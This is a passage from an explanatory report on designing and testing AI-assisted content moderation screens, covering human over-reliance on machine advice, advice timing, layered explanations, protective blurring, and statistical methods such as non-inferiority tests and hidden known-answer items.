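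Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice also rules out any saving in time. If the law students with the court assistant had had to decide first, they would have lost the time it saved them and spent more reading its advice. A moderator with a strict quota could easily rush the initial decision.

In return, the platform also gets two separate judgments. Suppose a reviewer is right 85% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 71% of yes-or-no decisions, and about 96% of those shared answers will be right. The reviewer could then skip the machine's reasons for the items they agree on and reconsider only the other 29%. In practice the errors are related, because people do worse on the items that machines get wrong, as they did in both fact-checking experiments. More than 4% of the shared answers would therefore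 be wrong, and a second look at the disagreements would not find those errors.

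## Deciding when help appears, for which items, and how the screen is laid out

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's advice can reduce over-reliance, but it takes time that a moderator with a quota may not have. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested how the timing of advice matters when people are in a hurry.

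### Advice before or after a first answer

Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to find the medicine that accounted for the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, one that worked but accounted for fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 0.70 on average.

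One group of players had no help. A second saw the recommendation and a short reason alongside the puzzle. A third saw them only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth got a random mixture of all three. To create time pressure, the researchers put two countdown clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle. The puzzle clock allowed 60 seconds and turned red when the time ran out, but players could still answer after that.

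In the first experiment, 159 people alternated every five minutes between working with and without a timer. With the timer on, players who saw advice first scored 0.72 and took 39 seconds per puzzle. Those who saw it afterwards scored 0.75 and took 56 seconds. Those with a mixture of the two scored 0.65, significantly lower than the other groups, and took 44 seconds. The effect of the timer is hard to judge because people who had worked with it stayed fast after it was removed. Moderators might also keep hurrying for a while after a platform relaxes a quota.

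Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without clocks. "Bad advice" in the table means a recommendation of a wrong or second-best medicine.

| Advice | Score, no clocks | Seconds | Bad advice accepted | Score, clocks | Seconds | Bad advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 | 86 | | 0.51 | 44 | |
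| Before | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

The researchers plot these results with time along the bottom and accuracy up the side, so a design whose point is higher and further left than another's is better on both measures. If one design is more accurate but slower, the choice depends on how serious an error would be. Without clocks, the three designs with advice differ so little that the differences could be due to chance. With clocks, people work faster in every design. Among the three designs with advice, advice first gains the most speed and loses hardly any accuracy. The design with no advice gains even more speed, but its accuracy falls steeply.

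Under time pressure, seeing advice first rather than afterwards saved 14 seconds per puzzle and lowered the score by 0.02. At face value, delaying the advice is worthwhile only if a full point is worth more than about 12 minutes. However, the two scores didn't differ significantly. The extra time needed to gain a point could be under four minutes, or the delay might not have improved accuracy at all.

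People who saw advice first accepted 59% of the bad recommendations instead of 44%, but they scored only slightly lower. Because 40% of the recommendations were bad, the difference meant about six more bad recommendations accepted per hundred puzzles. Half of the bad recommendations still earned half a point, and some players would have got those puzzles wrong anyway. Accepting bad advice would be a greater concern on a platform whose machine makes rarer but more harmful mistakes.

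*Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI, treats it as well established that time pressure increases reliance on tools. The evidence is more mixed when people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the AI less. Perhaps people in a hurry keep the first answer they have, whether it is the machine's or their own.

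People may also skip the explanation once they have decided. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and a test hidden in the explanations showed that the vast majority did not read every explanation in detail. The paper suggests that people may read closely only when the AI disagrees with them.

### Which reviewers and which posts

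Swaroop and colleagues also tested whether some people benefit from deciding first by comparing players who often accepted bad advice with those who seldom did, among those who had worked with clocks and a mixture of help. On hard puzzles, the frequent accepters scored 55% when advice came first and 70% when it came after they had made their own decision. On easy puzzles, they were just as accurate, and faster, when advice came first. For players who seldom accepted bad advice, deciding first on hard puzzles took longer and did not improve accuracy.

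The researchers did this analysis after the fact, and each group probably had only about two dozen people, so the 15-point gain is worth testing in another experiment. Over-reliance was fairly stable, though, since how often people accepted bad advice in the first half of the session predicted how often they did so in the second.

Other researchers have also tried fitting the help to the person. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) found that people's decisions to rely on an AI depended strongly on how much they trusted it beforehand, both for members of the public answering science questions and for doctors making diagnoses. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes software by Buçinca and Gajos that learns which kind of help to show. In many cases, people using it did better than either people or the AI alone. However, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) found in *Personalising AI assistance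 based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* that earlier help affects how people use later help. A moderator who switches from one design to another may therefore keep habits formed with the first.

A simpler approach is to show rationales only on selected posts. Suppose a queue of 1,000 posts contains 200 hard ones, and a rationale takes five seconds to read. Showing one on every post adds 5,000 seconds of reading, while showing one only on the hard posts adds 1,000. If correct rationales cut the error rate on hard posts from 30% to 23% and don't affect easy posts, both approaches prevent 14 errors. That is about six minutes of reading per prevented error when every post has a rationale, and 71 seconds when only the hard posts do.

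The software has to predict which posts are hard. If only 120 of the 200 posts it picks are hard, the 1,000 seconds prevent about eight errors, or one every two minutes. If it picks no better than chance, preventing one error again takes six minutes.

Low machine confidence is the obvious sign that an item is hard, but it also means the machine's rationale is more likely to be wrong. The results of *BiasX* suggest that on subtly toxic posts, a correct rationale prevents roughly seven errors per hundred posts and an incorrect one causes about five. The fact-checking software that Jain and colleagues tested was right about 60% of the time on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. If 60% of the rationales on the 200 hard posts were correct, they would prevent only four or five errors on balance, with nearly four minutes of extra review time per error prevented.

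A platform could instead estimate difficulty from how often moderators have disagreed about similar posts, and reserve rationales for posts that are hard for people but not for the machine. When the machine's confidence is also low, showing evidence without a verdict is probably safer.

But moderators would soon notice if posts without a rationale were usually easy, and they may then read those posts less carefully, including the ones on which the machine is confidently wrong. They may also trust occasional help too much. In the second alien experiment, people without clocks accepted more bad advice when they saw advice first on about a third of the puzzles than when they saw it first on all of them. With clocks, that difference disappeared, perhaps because over-reliance was already high.

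### A verdict that opens into evidence

A layered display shows a short verdict first and lets the moderator open it to see the reasons and evidence. The moderator therefore decides, in part, which items to see explained.

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, built such a display for Reddit. Several small models, each trained on one community or one kind of violation, vote on whether to remove a comment. GPT-4o then turns the record of the vote into three layers. In one example, the top line reads "Review: Hate Speech; Low Consensus". The next layer names the most relevant model and gives the consensus as two models out of five. The last gives the decision ("remove"), a confidence of 0.58 and two suspicious phrases, "go back to your country" and "lmao". A moderator who reads only the top line learns that the models disagreed, but not which phrases were suspicious or that the overall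 decision was to remove the comment.

Goyal and colleagues checked 120 of these explanations by hand and found that all matched the record of the vote. But an accurate report of a vote can still support a wrong decision, because the vote itself can be wrong. The system's best F1 score was 0.72 on communities that the models had not learned from. The researchers did not measure how the display affected moderators' trust or decision time, which they list as a limitation.

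Untested claims for layered displays are common. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes a summary that expands into the relevant passages and says it reduces cognitive load, but leaves the evaluation for later. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues comes closer to a test, because people had to click on a box to read each piece of evidence. But the boxes started closed for everyone, so we can't tell from the results what difference it would have made to show the evidence from the start.

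The effect depends mainly on when moderators open the evidence. Suppose the verdict takes two seconds to read and the evidence another ten. If moderators open the evidence for a quarter of posts, the average reading time falls from 12 seconds to 4.5. But if 350 of 1,000 flags are wrong and moderators open the evidence no more often for those, they will judge about 260 wrong flags from only the post and the one-line verdict. A platform could reduce this risk by opening the evidence automatically whenever consensus is low.

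### Faults in 120 video advertisements

Layout matters more when one item can have several kinds of fault. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, describe a screen for reviewing 15-second AI-generated product advertisements. It has questions about the product, the rest of the picture, pronunciation, the script, sound and captions. AI models called judges each check one of these aspects, and their findings appear under the matching question. The reviewer has to accept or reject every finding and can add others.

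Five reviewers used this screen on 120 ads, which contained 562 scenes. Two people later reviewed 60 of the ads with the findings hidden. In 58% of the scenes in these 60 ads, a majority of the reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong. The two who didn't see them marked it as wrong in an average of 26% of scenes. One person reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes when the findings were shown and 19% when they were hidden.

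Either the findings helped reviewers see real faults, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, or reviewers agreed with the machine too readily. A rough calculation favours the first explanation. People labelled 120 scenes from other ads without seeing any AI output, and the product judge flagged 26 of the 29 faulty scenes and 30 of the 91 sound ones. In the 60 ads, it flagged 68% of scenes. If its error rates were the same for both sets, about 62% of all scenes in the 60 ads were faulty, which is close to the share reviewers marked as faulty with the findings on screen.

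However, the judge may have raised more false alarms on these ads, and nobody labelled the ads without its help. The screen also made agreement easy, because accepting a finding filled in the answer. Reviewers still rejected some findings, including 153 of the 187 pronunciation flags. The accuracy of the additional product marks matters because one wrong product scene is enough to reject an ad under the company's rules. By the majority's marks, 117 of the 120 ads would fail.

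The script judge missed most of the problems that reviewers found, although the product judge flagged 91% of the scenes in which any reviewer marked the product as wrong. If the screen had skipped the script question whenever the script judge found nothing, the question would have been missing from 60 of the 88 reviews in which a person marked a script problem. Agarwaal and colleagues therefore ask every question on every ad. On a moderation screen, this would mean listing the other rules that a post might break, even when the machine has flagged only one.

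The findings may also help reviewers who are losing concentration. With findings hidden, the person who reviewed the ads both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while their median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings shown, their marks held roughly steady. The other reviewer who worked without findings also sped up but didn't mark fewer scenes, so the decline may be one person's habit.

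According to Agarwaal and colleagues, a review took a median of 4.1 minutes with findings and 2.9 without. At $20 an hour, a reviewer's time costs about $1.40 per ad with findings and $1.00 without, excluding the cost of running the AI judges. Reviewers marked about one and a half more scenes per ad with findings, so each additional mark took roughly 50 extra seconds. If only half of those marks were right, each additional real fault would have taken about 100 seconds.

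The comparison is imprecise because different people did the reviews, and one of the two who worked without findings was seeing the ads for a second time. The other, who was new to them, took 3.4 minutes. The timer also started only when a reviewer gave the first answer, so the figures leave out the time spent on the product question, which came first and was where the findings made the most difference. Extra time alone probably doesn't explain the additional marks. Reviews without findings that took at least 4.1 minutes marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority with findings on the same ads.

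### Covering what is unpleasant to read

A screen can also hide parts of an item to protect moderators who look at hateful or violent material all day. Park and colleagues' HateBuffer hides which group a comment attacks and replaces offensive words with milder ones. In its full version, moderators can click to see the original text.

Park and colleagues had 80 people judge 100 Korean news comments each, half of them hateful. The control group saw the original words with the target and the offensive expressions marked, so the study compares hiding those words with highlighting them. The share of harmless comments removed isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

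| What people saw | Accuracy | Hateful comments removed | Harmless comments removed | Minutes per 100 comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original words | 0.79 | 62% | 4% | 18.07 |
| Target covered | 0.75 | 54% | 4% | 18.13 |
| Offensive words rephrased | 0.80 | 67% | 7% | 26.10 |
| Both, with originals on request | 0.79 | 71% | 13% | 25.17 |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but with only 20 people in each, the study could have missed a difference of about seven points. Rephrasing added around five seconds per comment, a significant difference.

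Park and colleagues point out that people using the full system removed more hateful comments than any other group, and suggest that uncertainty made people think harder. But these users also removed more harmless comments, so the differences, if real, seem to reflect a looser criterion for removal rather than greater skill. One participant who saw rephrased comments described imagining the worst case and deleting on that basis.

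The system did not measurably protect people's mood. On a scale from −24 to +24, the balance of positive over negative feelings fell from 12.0 to 2.0 in the control group and from 10.4 to −0.3 with the full system. Fatigue rose in every group, with no significant difference. Yet people rated the hidden or rephrased comments as less hateful, and 75% of those who saw only rephrased words said the feature protected their wellbeing. Park and colleagues suspect longer exposure and the effort of guessing the originals offset the benefit of milder words. The session may also have been too short for a benefit to appear.

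Rephrasing a post can remove the violation. If the Harker post were rephrased as "Norlanders are a nuisance", a moderator would see no comparison with animals and might leave it up. Covering the name of the targeted group causes a similar problem when that name is a slur. Some participants who had kept such comments wanted to delete them once they saw the original word.

*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested blurring with crowdworkers who sorted images into sexual, violent and safe ones. A medium blur that workers couldn't remove lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and a strong one by 27. When workers could clear a strong blur with a slider, by clicking, or by hovering over part of the image, accuracy didn't differ significantly from accuracy with clear images. Completion times didn't differ significantly between any of the designs.

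People who hovered were also the least likely to expect the work to drain them emotionally: 18% agreed that it would, compared with 40% of those who saw clear images and 51% of those who had to click. Das and colleagues recommend hovering for this reason. A moderator may be able to recognise nudity or blood from a glimpse of a small area, but usually has to understand a whole sentence to judge it.

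The two studies' results may differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. After showing people only nine images, Das and colleagues asked how exhausted they would feel if this were their job, while Park and colleagues asked how people felt at that moment. Professionals may also react differently. In an earlier test that Das and colleagues describe, blurred images irritated Google's moderators, but greyscale ones improved their mood.

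## Testing a design before reviewers depend on it

Professionals don't always react as crowdworkers do, so other people's experiments are only a rough guide to how a screen will perform. Before switching everyone to a new screen, a platform should test it on its own moderators, with posts from its own queue, and compare the results with those from the old screen.

### Deciding what may get worse

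The platform first has to decide whether the new screen should improve speed or accuracy, and how much of the other it is willing to lose. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify makes this kind of decision. A change must improve a success metric, such as minutes of music played, without reducing any guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, by more than a limit set beforehand. A test of highlights would use decision time as the success metric and accuracy as the guardrail. A test of written reasons would swap the two, because written reasons tend to slow people down.

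The limit on how much accuracy a design may lose should be no higher than the point where the extra errors cancel out the time saved. If highlights save six seconds per post and an error is as bad as losing five minutes, the highlights are worth using only if accuracy falls by less than two percentage points (6 seconds divided by 300). If an error is as bad as losing ten minutes, accuracy must fall by less than one point. Medical researchers often accept larger losses. According to *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, the median limit was eight points among trials that set one as a difference in percentages. For highlights that save six seconds per post, an eight-point loss is worth accepting only if an error is less bad than losing 75 seconds.

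The platform should set a separate limit for accuracy on wrong flags, because overall accuracy can hide a serious loss there.

### Building a realistic test queue

To measure accuracy, the platform needs known-answer items, meaning posts with an agreed correct decision. It can draw flagged posts at random from the recent queue and have two experienced moderators judge each one separately, without seeing the machine's output, since they might copy its mistakes into the answer key. A third moderator can settle disagreements. Posts that still have no agreed answer can't count towards accuracy, but they should stay in the test because removing them would make the test queue easier than the real one.

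A random draw also includes the machine's real mistakes at their usual rate. Some will be wrong flags, and others correct flags with wrong explanations, such as one that describes the Harker post as a threat.

Wrong flags are the most useful cases for detecting over-reliance, but adding more of them to a test can change how reviewers behave, because people act differently when the thing they are looking for is common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, so that about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%. They also knew by then that they were in a study, but Evans and colleagues doubt that this explains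 the gap, because motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real.

If 10% of flags are wrong, moderators looking for wrong flags are in a similar position to the radiologists. A test in which half the flags are wrong would probably make them seem better at catching mistakes than they are.

### Assigning the screens and timing the decisions

If every moderator uses both screens, differences in their general speed and skill largely cancel out. The platform should randomly choose which screen each moderator uses first. Each post should appear equally often on both screens, but no moderator should see the same post twice.

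Moderators also need practice on each screen before their times are counted. In the Snapchat experiment, Calabrese and colleagues discarded the first 20 posts on each screen, or about six minutes of work. This was probably too little, since all the moderators who slowed down with tags had started with them. Their pilot is worth copying. One moderator judged the same 100 posts on all three screens and was 93% accurate each time, which suggested that the moderator was judging the posts and not the explanations.

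Some recorded times will be far too long because the reviewer was interrupted. Calabrese and colleagues removed times more than three standard deviations from each moderator's average. A platform should choose its rule before seeing the results. In simulations for *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, freedom to choose between the mean and the median raised the rate of false findings from 5% to 8%, and trying every method in the study raised it above 15%. Even a rule chosen in advance can produce too many false findings. *Multiverse simulation to explore the impact of analytical choices* found one combination of outlier rule and statistical model that gave them 19.3% of the time. A platform can check its own analysis by repeatedly splitting old logs from a single screen into two random groups and counting how often the analysis finds a difference between them, since any such finding is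 false.

The outlier rule should remove the time but keep the decision, because a wrong decision still counts even if the moderator took a phone call before making it.

A suitable model for the time that moderator i spends on post j is

time = a + b·s + rᵢ + dᵢ·s + pⱼ + noise,

where s is 0 for the old screen and 1 for the new one. The average effect of the new screen is b. The other terms allow for the moderator's usual speed (rᵢ), the moderator's own response to the new screen (dᵢ) and the time that the post usually takes (pⱼ). A similar model for yes-or-no outcomes works for accuracy. Without dᵢ, which the Snapchat model lacked, b looks more certain than it is. Leaving out pⱼ can have the same effect if the test reuses a small set of posts.

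### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two screens are equally accurate and measures how surprising the results would be if that were true. Small studies rarely produce surprising results, so a platform could make almost any screen look harmless by testing it on too few posts. Treating a nonsignificant result as proof of equivalence is a common mistake in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a survey of 88 reports that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, researchers had based the claim on such a result.

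A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new screen is worse by at least the limit, which statisticians call the margin. If C is accuracy with the old screen, T is accuracy with the new one and M is the margin, the platform has to find enough evidence to reject

C − T ≥ M.

*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes a simple way to do this. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and the new screen passes if the whole interval is on the better side of the margin. This amounts to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

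The invented results below show how the two tests can disagree when the margin is two points.

| Decisions per screen | Old screen | New screen | Change in points (90% interval) | Significant difference? | Passes non-inferiority test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 85.0% | 81.0% | −4.0 (−8.4 to +0.4) | No | No |
| 4,000 | 85.0% | 84.6% | −0.4 (−1.7 to +0.9) | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 85.0% | 84.2% | −0.8 (−1.4 to −0.2) | Yes | Yes |

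With 400 decisions per screen, testers could truthfully report no statistically significant change in accuracy, even though the new screen might have lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. With 20,000 decisions per screen, the drop in accuracy is statistically significant but small enough for the platform to accept.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening used the method at full scale. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The main measure was how many women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, after the radiologists had found nothing. The margin allowed this rate to be up to 20% higher with AI. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88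 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of the interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed.

AI also cut the screen-reading workload by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The software sent some examinations to one radiologist instead of two, so this figure doesn't show that radiologists read faster. But the accuracy result is convincing because later diagnoses revealed the missed cancers, regardless of the original assessments by the radiologists or the software.

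### How many decisions a test needs

If both screens are equally accurate, the approximate number of decisions needed on each is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ M²,

where p is accuracy. The number 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% test, and 0.842 gives 80% power, which means that an equally accurate screen has an 80% chance of passing. With 85% accuracy and a two-point margin, n is about 3,900. At 18 seconds per decision, that is about 20 hours of work on each screen.

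Halving the margin quadruples the number of decisions needed. The formula also assumes that the new screen does not lower accuracy. If it lowers accuracy by half a point, only 1.5 points of the margin remain, and the test needs about 7,000 decisions per screen.

If the two-point margin must also hold for the 10% of posts on which the machine is wrong, and accuracy there is similar, the test needs 3,900 decisions on those posts per screen. Collecting them takes about 39,000 decisions per screen in total, or nearly 200 hours. Moderators are often less accurate on such posts, and at 70% accuracy the total rises to about 65,000 per screen. A platform that can't run a test that large could accept a five-point margin on those posts, which at 85% accuracy lowers the total to about 6,300 per screen.

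These figures assume that every decision is independent, but 200 decisions by one moderator are weaker evidence about moderators in general than one decision by each of 200 moderators. Having each moderator use both screens cancels out differences in general skill, but not differences in how moderators respond to the new screen. Suppose the screen's effect on accuracy varies between moderators with a standard deviation of three points, and each moderator makes 200 decisions per screen. The test then needs about 34 moderators and a total of 6,800 decisions per screen, instead of 3,900. With fewer than 14 moderators, the test would be too small however many decisions each one made.

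The problem is worse for wrong flags, because each moderator sees only about 20 of them per screen. If the effect on these posts has a standard deviation of ten points, the test needs about 350 moderators and 70,000 decisions per screen. Few platforms could run a test that large before launch, so most will have to accept a wider margin or keep measuring afterwards.

Requiring the screen to pass two accuracy tests further increases the number of decisions needed. Schultzberg and colleagues show that when a change must pass every guardrail test, the power of each test needs adjusting but the 5% significance level does not. If a harmless screen has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. Giving each test 90% power keeps the combined chance at 80% or more, but raises the number of decisions needed from 3,900 to about 5,500.

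Speed usually takes fewer decisions to measure than accuracy. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for laboratory experiments on reaction time, for example 40 people responding to 40 items. With 1,600 decisions per screen, the 90% interval for a change in accuracy extends about 2.1 percentage points either way. Even if the new and old screens had the same measured accuracy, the test could not rule out a two-point drop. An experiment designed only to measure speed can easily find that a new screen saves time without establishing whether it reduces accuracy.

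### From 20 minutes to under one

Speed claims need a closer look. For example, *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* reports that three experts in a pilot study cut their time per article from 20 minutes to under one, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at the 20 minutes or whether the same experts screened comparable articles with and without the pipeline.

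The two times may be for different tasks. The paper reports 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and for yes-or-no decisions these two figures imply that yes and no were about equally common. But all 16 articles in the paper's main test belonged in the literature review, so if the experts were judging articles, they wrongly rejected about half of them. They may instead have been judging individual passages, and checking a passage that software has already found takes much less work than reading an article.

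The pilot also did not measure errors independently. In the main test, the experts mostly agreed with the software, which would have accepted only eight of the 16 articles under its strictest rule. Because the set had no unsuitable articles, it also can't show whether the help leads people to accept articles they should reject. The paper acknowledges that explanations may anchor reviewers' judgments and calls for studies of their net effect on accuracy and efficiency.

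A saving of 19 minutes per article could justify some loss of accuracy. If reviewers made one extra error in every ten articles, they would save about three hours for each extra error, which would be worthwhile if the error did less harm than losing those hours. Leaving an important study out of a medical review could easily do more harm than that.

### Two tests with the same fraud analysts

Even a careful experiment with professionals can mislead if the task is unrealistic. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with three professional analysts who reviewed suspicious purchases for an online shop. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same analysts and came to different conclusions.

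In both tests, the analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's fraud score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six details that had influenced the score most, in red if they suggested fraud and in green if they didn't. LIME, SHAP and a similar tool called TreeInterpreter produced the lists.

| What analysts saw | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2022 | Accuracy, 2022 |
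| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase details only | 59.5 s | 62.0% | 79.2 s | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 44.6 s | 51.0% | 51.3 s | 82.2% |
| Also LIME | 50.3 s | 58.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% |
| Also SHAP | 45.7 s | 59.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 43.0 s | 56.5% | 65.6 s | 80.9% |
| Also randomly chosen details | | | 56.3 s | 82.7% |
| Also irrelevant details | | | 62.2 s | 81.2% |

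In the first test, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down by 6 to 16 seconds without a significant change in accuracy.

The results differ partly because Jesus and colleagues made half the purchases fraudulent, whereas Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real rate of 15%. In the first test, analysts with only the purchase details caught 36% of the fraud and wrongly declined 16% of honest purchases. With SHAP, they caught 31% and wrongly declined 12%. Analysts are therefore slightly more accurate without SHAP when half the purchases are fraudulent. If the same error rates held in a queue with 15% fraud, they would be more accurate with SHAP, at 79.5% against 77%.

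The fraud rate doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in the first test, since the same calculation still shows lower accuracy with the score than with the purchase details alone. That result may have been partly chance, because each of those two screens was tested on only 200 purchases. Jesus and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of 15 points.

Accuracy was a poor measure in the second test too, because an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than any group in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. After consulting the analysts, they counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase's value. They counted a declined honest purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value, because the customer might pay another way and would probably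 come back.

By this measure, the score made no significant difference. The loss was 9.5% without it and 8.9% with it. With the score, analysts declined fewer honest purchases, which raised their accuracy, but they caught only about half the fraud either way. With real explanations, the loss was between 9.7% and 11.6%.

Most of the time saved in the second test may have come from analysts consulting colleagues less often. Analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and the researchers added ten minutes each time an analyst did so. The score cut the share of purchases passed on from 5.9% to 2.2%. If the published averages include the added time, as the paper implies, this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved, and analysts' own decisions became only about six seconds faster.

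Analysts rated explanations based on random and irrelevant details much lower than real ones, but their decisions were about as good with either. Real explanations also made analysts more confident without making them more accurate. A platform could include a similar placebo, such as highlights on random words, to test whether the content of the help matters.

The second test doesn't show that explanations are harmless, though. Analysts caught 49% of fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% when they also saw a real explanation. There were only about 75 fraudulent purchases on each screen, so the drop could be chance or a real and serious loss. All the analysts used the screens in the same order, so practice may explain part of the differences. One analyst said the experiment was less stressful than real work because they had fewer purchases to review in the time available. A platform can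 avoid some of these problems by running its test during ordinary shifts.

### Checks after launch

A screen can pass its test and still cause problems later, as moderators form habits and the mix of posts changes. The platform can tell these causes apart if it leaves a small, randomly chosen group of moderators on the old screen. If accuracy falls on both screens, the posts have probably become harder, but if it falls only on the new one, the screen is the more likely cause.

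Hidden known-answer items can measure accuracy during normal work. None of the radiologists in the experiment by Evans and colleagues reported recognising a planted case in their daily work, and Evans and colleagues suggest using the method for routine quality checks. Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

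Suppose 50 moderators each judge 1,000 posts a day, including ten hidden test posts whose correct answers are known. In eight days the team makes 4,000 decisions on test posts, roughly enough to detect a two-point fall in accuracy if differences between moderators are small. One moderator makes only 200 in 20 working days, and the 90% interval for that person's accuracy extends about four points either way, so a small change in one person's score is weak evidence that their accuracy has changed.

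The hidden items can also change what moderators notice. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two target letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added displays. If all of a platform's hidden items involve quoted slurs, moderators may get better at spotting that mistake but not others, and their scores will overstate how well they spot mistakes overall. The platform should vary the items and keep adding new ones from recent mistakes.

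Among the hidden items, the platform should track how often moderators accept wrong flags and how often they accept right ones. If both rates rise, moderators are probably becoming more willing to accept any flag. If only the rate for wrong flags rises, they are getting worse at telling wrong flags from right ones. The platform can't measure this in the ordinary queue, because nobody knows which of those flags are wrong. Agarwaal and colleagues give a similar warning about accepted findings on their advertising screen. Agreement between reviewers isn't proof of accuracy either, because they may simply be following the same machine. One of Agarwaal and colleagues' reviewers marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden. With the findings shown, that reviewer marked 59%, close to the other reviewers' 64%.

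Decision times usually fall as people get used to a screen. A fall is welcome if accuracy on the hidden items, including wrong flags, holds steady. If moderators also accept wrong flags more often, they may have stopped checking. A rise in decision time can be harmless, for example when software starts to handle the easy posts and leaves moderators with the hard ones.

Appeals give evidence that doesn't depend on the answer key, provided that the people who decide them judge the post before seeing the machine's reason. The platform should count overturned decisions per 1,000 removals as well as the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose that for every 1,000 removals, 40 authors appeal and 12 win before the launch, while 60 appeal and 15 win afterward. The success rate falls from 30% to 25%, but the number of known mistakes per 1,000 removals rises by a quarter. Authors' appeals don't cover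 violations that moderators left up, so the platform also needs a second moderator to review a random sample of the posts that the first one cleared.
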